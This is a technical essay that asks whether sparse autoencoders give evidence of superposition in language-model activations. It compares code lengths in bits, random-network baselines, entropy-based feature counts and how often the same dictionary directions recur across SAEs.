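Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) examined this failure more closely in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They also made artificial activations from known sparse features, and compared SAEs with a slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately. When they gave the slower method the true dictionary, it recovered the features almost perfectly, even with 10,000 of them and in combinations absent from the training data. With an SAE's dictionary, however, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because the dictionary's directions were wrong and no encoder could make up for that.

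More training data didn't correct the directions the SAEs learned. It did help a classical method that alternates between learning the codes and learning the directions, which recovered nearly all of 100 features from about 1,000 samples. But with 5,000 features, its directions were mostly wrong too. So there may be a better dictionary for a language model's activations that no current method can find.

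There may also be a limit on what an SAE's encoder can recover from an activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims that researchers often merge. *Linear representation* means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature's value is, to within a small error, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If at most k of m features are active, a nonlinear method can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), while a linear readout needs roughly k² log m dimensions.

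Both formulas allow far more features than dimensions, so superposition is possible either way, but the linear readout works only when far fewer features are active. In an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovering a million features with 100 active takes about 920 dimensions nonlinearly and about 20,000 linearly. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and a nonlinear step to the readout, as an SAE's encoder does, hardly changes the number of dimensions needed.

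In the artificial data, nonlinear recovery began to work at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number. By that rule, 65 active features out of 25,000 need about 774 dimensions, and 150 need about 1,535 (own calculation). GPT-2 has 768, so if 150 features were active at once, even a perfect dictionary might not be enough to identify them.

A bit count for an SAE is an upper bound on what a sparse code needs. An SAE that uses fewer bits than the dense code shows that a shorter sparse code exists, but one that uses more doesn't rule this out, because a better dictionary could still beat the dense code.

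### A sparse code can win without superposition

The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. The table shows three kinds of artificial activations in 768 dimensions, none with more feature directions than dimensions. The second column gives the bits for a code designed for each kind of structure, at 7% error (own calculation):

| Structure of the activations | Code that uses it | Gaussian bound |
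|---|---|---|
| 768 clusters, one along each of 768 perpendicular directions, with 10% of the variance inside the clusters | 207 | 1,472 |
| 768 perpendicular directions, each active on 10% of tokens | 508 | 1,473 |
| No special directions, but half the tokens hold 95% of the variance | 1,014 | 1,473 |

An SAE could exploit the first two kinds by giving each cluster or direction its own latent, which would beat the Gaussian bound by a wide margin. PCA can't find the perpendicular directions in the second row because the variance is the same in every direction, but independent component analysis might find them.

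So beating the Gaussian bound, or even a well-designed PCA code, isn't evidence that there are more features than dimensions. The most useful control is a *complete* sparse dictionary, which has as many directions as the space has dimensions. If it reconstructs activations as accurately as an *overcomplete* dictionary (one with more directions than dimensions) using the same number of bits, the result isn't evidence for the extra directions.

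The two dictionaries shouldn't have the same L0, because specifying which latents are active takes fewer bits in a smaller dictionary. Choosing 65 latents out of 768 takes about 317 bits, compared with 647 for choosing 65 out of 25,000. With the 1,102 bits that the GPT-2 SAE uses, a complete dictionary of 768 latents could have about 97 active latents, or about 88 if each coefficient also has a sign (own calculation). Without signs, the 768-latent SAE would be at an unfair disadvantage, because it would need two latents for each direction that the network uses both positively and negatively.

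Even if the overcomplete dictionary gives the shorter code, explanations other than superposition remain possible. Activations can form more clusters than there are dimensions, and an SAE can give each cluster a latent even if the clusters never combine. Michaud and colleagues showed that an SAE can also cover a single circular feature with dozens of latents. A third code that assigns each token to one cluster would be a useful comparison, because it can't describe combinations of features. If the overcomplete dictionary gives a shorter code than this one too, it is at least using combinations.

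### The closest thing to this control

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) made nearly this comparison on a different kind of network, a transformer called PatchTST that forecasts time series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. Yıldırım trained a small single-layer version, then trained SAEs on the layer's internal activations. The SAEs had half as many latents as the activations had dimensions, the same number, or four times as many.

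Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions gave almost the same forecasts at every width. On average, the largest and smallest dictionaries differed by 0.214% in forecast error. Yıldırım also multiplied each of the ten most active latents by five, which barely changed the forecasts. He concludes that these benchmarks don't require superposition, though he doesn't rule out that some forecasting models use it.

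Forecast error may be too insensitive for this purpose. Even the dictionary with half as many latents as dimensions raised the error by less than 4% in every test, so a wider dictionary had little added error to remove. Reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, but L0 rose too.

The published figures allow a rough comparison in bits. The table takes the complete dictionary as the starting point. It shows how many bits the fourfold dictionary adds per activation, and how many a dense correction would need at most to reduce the error by the same amount (own calculation for forecasts 96 steps ahead, with 7-bit coefficients and equally common latents, not counting the dictionaries):

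| Dataset | Dimensions | Bits added by the wider dictionary | Dense correction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 30 | 18 |
| Electricity | 256 | 10 | 12 |
| Traffic | 192 | 13 | 8 |
| ETTh2 (transformer temperatures) | 32 | 59 | 7 |

The complete dictionary with a correction gives a shorter code on three of these four datasets, and also on the four that the table leaves out. On electricity, the code lengths are too close to tell which is shorter. The traffic result reverses for the three longer forecasts, where the wider dictionary adds 9 or 10 bits but could save more than 20. These code lengths mostly support Yıldırım's conclusion, though the longer traffic forecasts may be an exception that forecast error alone would not have revealed. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a language model, where superposition is much more plausible.

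### Does an SAE assume what it is meant to test?

An SAE's design assumes that activations are sums of a few directions from a long list. Training therefore returns a long list of overlapping directions with only a few active at a time, whatever the data, so citing those directions as evidence of superposition would be circular.

The worry applies to real language models as well as artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each SAE random. One version kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, another let them move only slightly, and a third kept a random encoder. These baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on a description test and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and they did slightly better than the fully trained SAEs on a test of editing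 the model's knowledge.

"Only slightly" understates how far the directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could come from training (own calculation). Even so, these scores can't show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

Counting bits removes much of the circularity. The comparison measures the length of the SAE's code, not its sparsity, and includes the bits needed to specify which directions the SAE uses for each token. If the activations were Gaussian, no code could beat the Gaussian bound. If the SAE's code beats that bound on new data, with every bit counted, the result therefore can't be an artifact of the SAE's assumptions.

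The advantage of learned directions also looks smaller when measured in bits. For Gemma-2-2B, a dense correction of at most 559 bits would close the gap between 79% and 85%. Encoding 160 active latents out of 73,728 takes about 2,761 bits, whether the dictionary is learned or random (own calculation).

A bit count still compares only the codes that someone tests, so the SAE may have the lowest count only because nobody tried a complete sparse dictionary or a cluster code. A short code can also have the wrong directions.

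Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide an example of the latter in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories, giving each of its wide layers 8,192 neurons but allowing only 8 to be active at once. Each wide layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of 8 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, which is the kind of structure an SAE is designed to find.

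An SAE trained on that output had 8,192 latents with 8 active, so a perfect solution was available. Its error was only 3.8%, but the average cosine between a true direction and the closest learned one was 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A *transcoder*, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

The SAE's message takes about 145 bits, while the Gaussian bound could be as high as 604 (own calculation). Unless the layer's spectrum is very uneven, the SAE's code is shorter. This would correctly indicate that the layer contains sparse structure, even though most of the SAE's individual directions would be wrong.

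### What random networks leave in place

Even if an overcomplete dictionary describes activations in fewer bits than any other code, the structure that makes this possible could come from the text and only be preserved by the network. One way to check is to compare a trained network with a random one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored the latents with a description test in which the same language model wrote and applied the descriptions. For the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. Reconstruction error was often similar too.

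In another version, every occurrence of a token got a new random vector instead of a consistent one. The description scores then fell almost to chance, and reconstruction was often much worse, so SAEs don't find patterns in just any input.

The difference between these versions shows what the random networks kept. Their weights were random, but "cat" still entered the network as the same vector every time. Some tokens were still common and others rare, and they appeared in the order of real text. An SAE can therefore give "cat" a latent even if the network has learned nothing about cats.

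A sparse code can beat a dense code by naming the current token and correcting the remaining error. Suppose the token determines 90% of an activation's variance in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Naming one of 50,257 tokens takes at most 15.6 bits, and reducing the error from 10% to 7% of the variance takes at most 198 more. The total is about 213 bits, while the Gaussian bound for a dense code with the same error is up to 1,473 bits (own calculation, assuming the dictionary is shared over many tokens). The dictionary would have 65 times as many directions as the space has dimensions, so an overcomplete dictionary would beat a complete one as well.

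This layer meets the literal definition of superposition because it represents 50,257 features in 768 dimensions, with only one active at a time. But most people are interested in the hypothesis for its claim that training leads a network to store its own concepts this way. The definition used here doesn't require the features to be learned, so anyone arguing about superposition should say which version they mean.

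Heap and colleagues suggest two ways random networks could produce such activations. If the input is already a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of a few different directions with the same coefficients. Random networks may also create sparse structure that the input lacked. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, and SAEs could encode the output about as sparsely for Gaussian noise as for inputs made of superposed features. They don't settle which effect matters more in a transformer.

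"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" reports one clear difference between trained and random networks. In the later layers of trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The paper measured scores and errors rather than bits, so we still don't know how much training shortens a sparse code. That reduction would be better evidence for learned superposition than the length of the sparse code in the trained network alone.

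### Turning entropy into a number of features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska and colleagues, December 2025) tries to measure superposition directly. It runs an SAE over many activations and calculates each latent's share of the total activity:

pᵢ = (sum of latent i's values) / (sum of all latents' values)

The entropy of these shares is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the number of *effective features* is F = e^H. If four latents each have a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If one has 97% and three have 1% each, F is about 1.2 (own calculation). For a layer with N neurons, ψ = F/N, and a value above 1 counts as superposition.

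Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The weights of these models show how much superposition there is, and the SAE-based measure correlated with that reference at 0.94. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, and F was 5,600, about 11 times the model's 512 dimensions (own calculation). Elsewhere the paper gives a peak of about 10,000 for the same layer, or 20 times the number of dimensions.

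Those values are hard to take literally. F can be as high as the number of latents, so it depends on the SAE's width. If an SAE with 25,000 latents were trained on 768-dimensional noise and used them all equally, ψ would be about 33. With a complete dictionary, ψ could never exceed 1, whatever the activations were like (own calculation). The formula also has no term for reconstruction error, so it doesn't penalize poor reconstruction.

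However, the measure doesn't always find superposition. On small transformers that sort or reverse a sequence, ψ stayed at or below 1. Performance collapsed when the researchers gave those models fewer dimensions than the effective features needed. On another artificial task, F stopped growing as the dictionary widened if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak.

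Bereska and colleagues seem right to recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings and not reading F as a literal count. F is a reasonable way to compare superposition between layers, but it can't establish that a layer has any, because F depends on an SAE, and using an SAE already assumes superposition.

### Making superposition on purpose

A more direct approach is to start with known sparse features, which the sparse transformer provides, and compress them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of the transformer's sparse layers, which has 8,192 neurons. The copy's error was 7.8%.

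They then measured how strongly each dense neuron responded when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of a sparse neuron's effect, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts and expressions of time. The dense neurons' weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons they combined, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version.

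The figure of 150 follows roughly from the other numbers. If 8,192 sparse neurons each affect 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron must be affected by 160 sparse neurons on average. The more informative result is that each sparse neuron affects only about 20 dense neurons, since it could have affected all of them.

The experiment shows that a dense layer can store thousands of sparse features from real text in overlapping form, which earlier work had shown mainly with invented features. But the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one, so the features were there from the start, and a dense layer trained in the usual way might learn something different.

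### Are better scores than PCA evidence?

Researchers cited interpretability scores as evidence for superposition before anyone measured code lengths in bits. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, descriptions of SAE latents generally predicted the latents' activity better than descriptions of principal components predicted theirs. Researchers still dispute whether this result is evidence about the network itself.

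Those who think a shorter sparse code would confirm the hypothesis point out that the result could have been different. If a network's main features lay along a few dense directions, at least the top principal components should be easy to describe. Instead, requiring sparsity produces noticeably clearer features, which suggests that the features themselves are sparse. If they are, a network trained for long enough on a complex problem would waste capacity by giving each feature its own dimension, so on this view superposition follows almost directly from sparsity.

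Sceptics reply that it was already obvious from what language models can do, without SAEs, that they represent more things than they have dimensions, and that the evidence for anything more specific is weak. They also object to comparing scores feature by feature, because an SAE has many times more latents than there are principal components, and each latent explains a tiny part of what the model does. Someone with a fixed amount of time might understand more of the model by studying principal components. Both methods score close to zero when judged by how much of the model's performance human explanations can reproduce.

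The defenders accept some of this and also concede that sparse features may seem clearer partly because people find it natural to sort things by yes-or-no properties.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about superposition. The scores are evidence that sparse directions are easier to describe, and perhaps that the network's features are sparse. But 768 sparse features would fit in 768 dimensions without overlap, and they would probably be easy to describe too, as Cunningham and colleagues' results with small dictionaries suggest. The prediction that a network would waste capacity without superposition is plausible for language, but the scores don't show it.

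Counting bits only partly addresses the objection about the number of latents. The count includes the bits needed to identify the SAE's latents from a longer list and to store its dictionary, but not the effort of understanding that dictionary. Someone would have to read about 33 times as many descriptions for the GPT-2 SAE as for the principal components (own calculation).

### Do the same directions keep coming back?

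If a network is built from a particular set of features, different SAEs should find many of the same ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if activations are exact sums of a few features, in sufficiently varied combinations, then the dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. They call the number of active features "description length", so the theorem doesn't measure length in bits.

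They tested the theory on two large models that turn texts into vectors, with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. When they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE had a match in another. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

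The comparison with PCA is weaker than it looks because, when several components have nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into one another. Two sets of components could then span the same space even though few of the individual components match.

The number of matches is more informative. Even 26% of 16,384 is about 4,260 directions, which is more than either model has dimensions (own calculation). When Peng and colleagues counted only unambiguous matches, the lowest share was 25%, or about 4,100. A complete sparse basis can't have that many distinct directions, so the matches are evidence for the step that a bit count tests least well.

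Finding the same directions in different collections doesn't rule out other explanations. The threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, was fairly loose. Clusters of similar texts could also make directions reappear, and so could particular words, as the results from random transformers suggest. Nobody has yet checked how many directions two SAEs would share if the network's weights were random.
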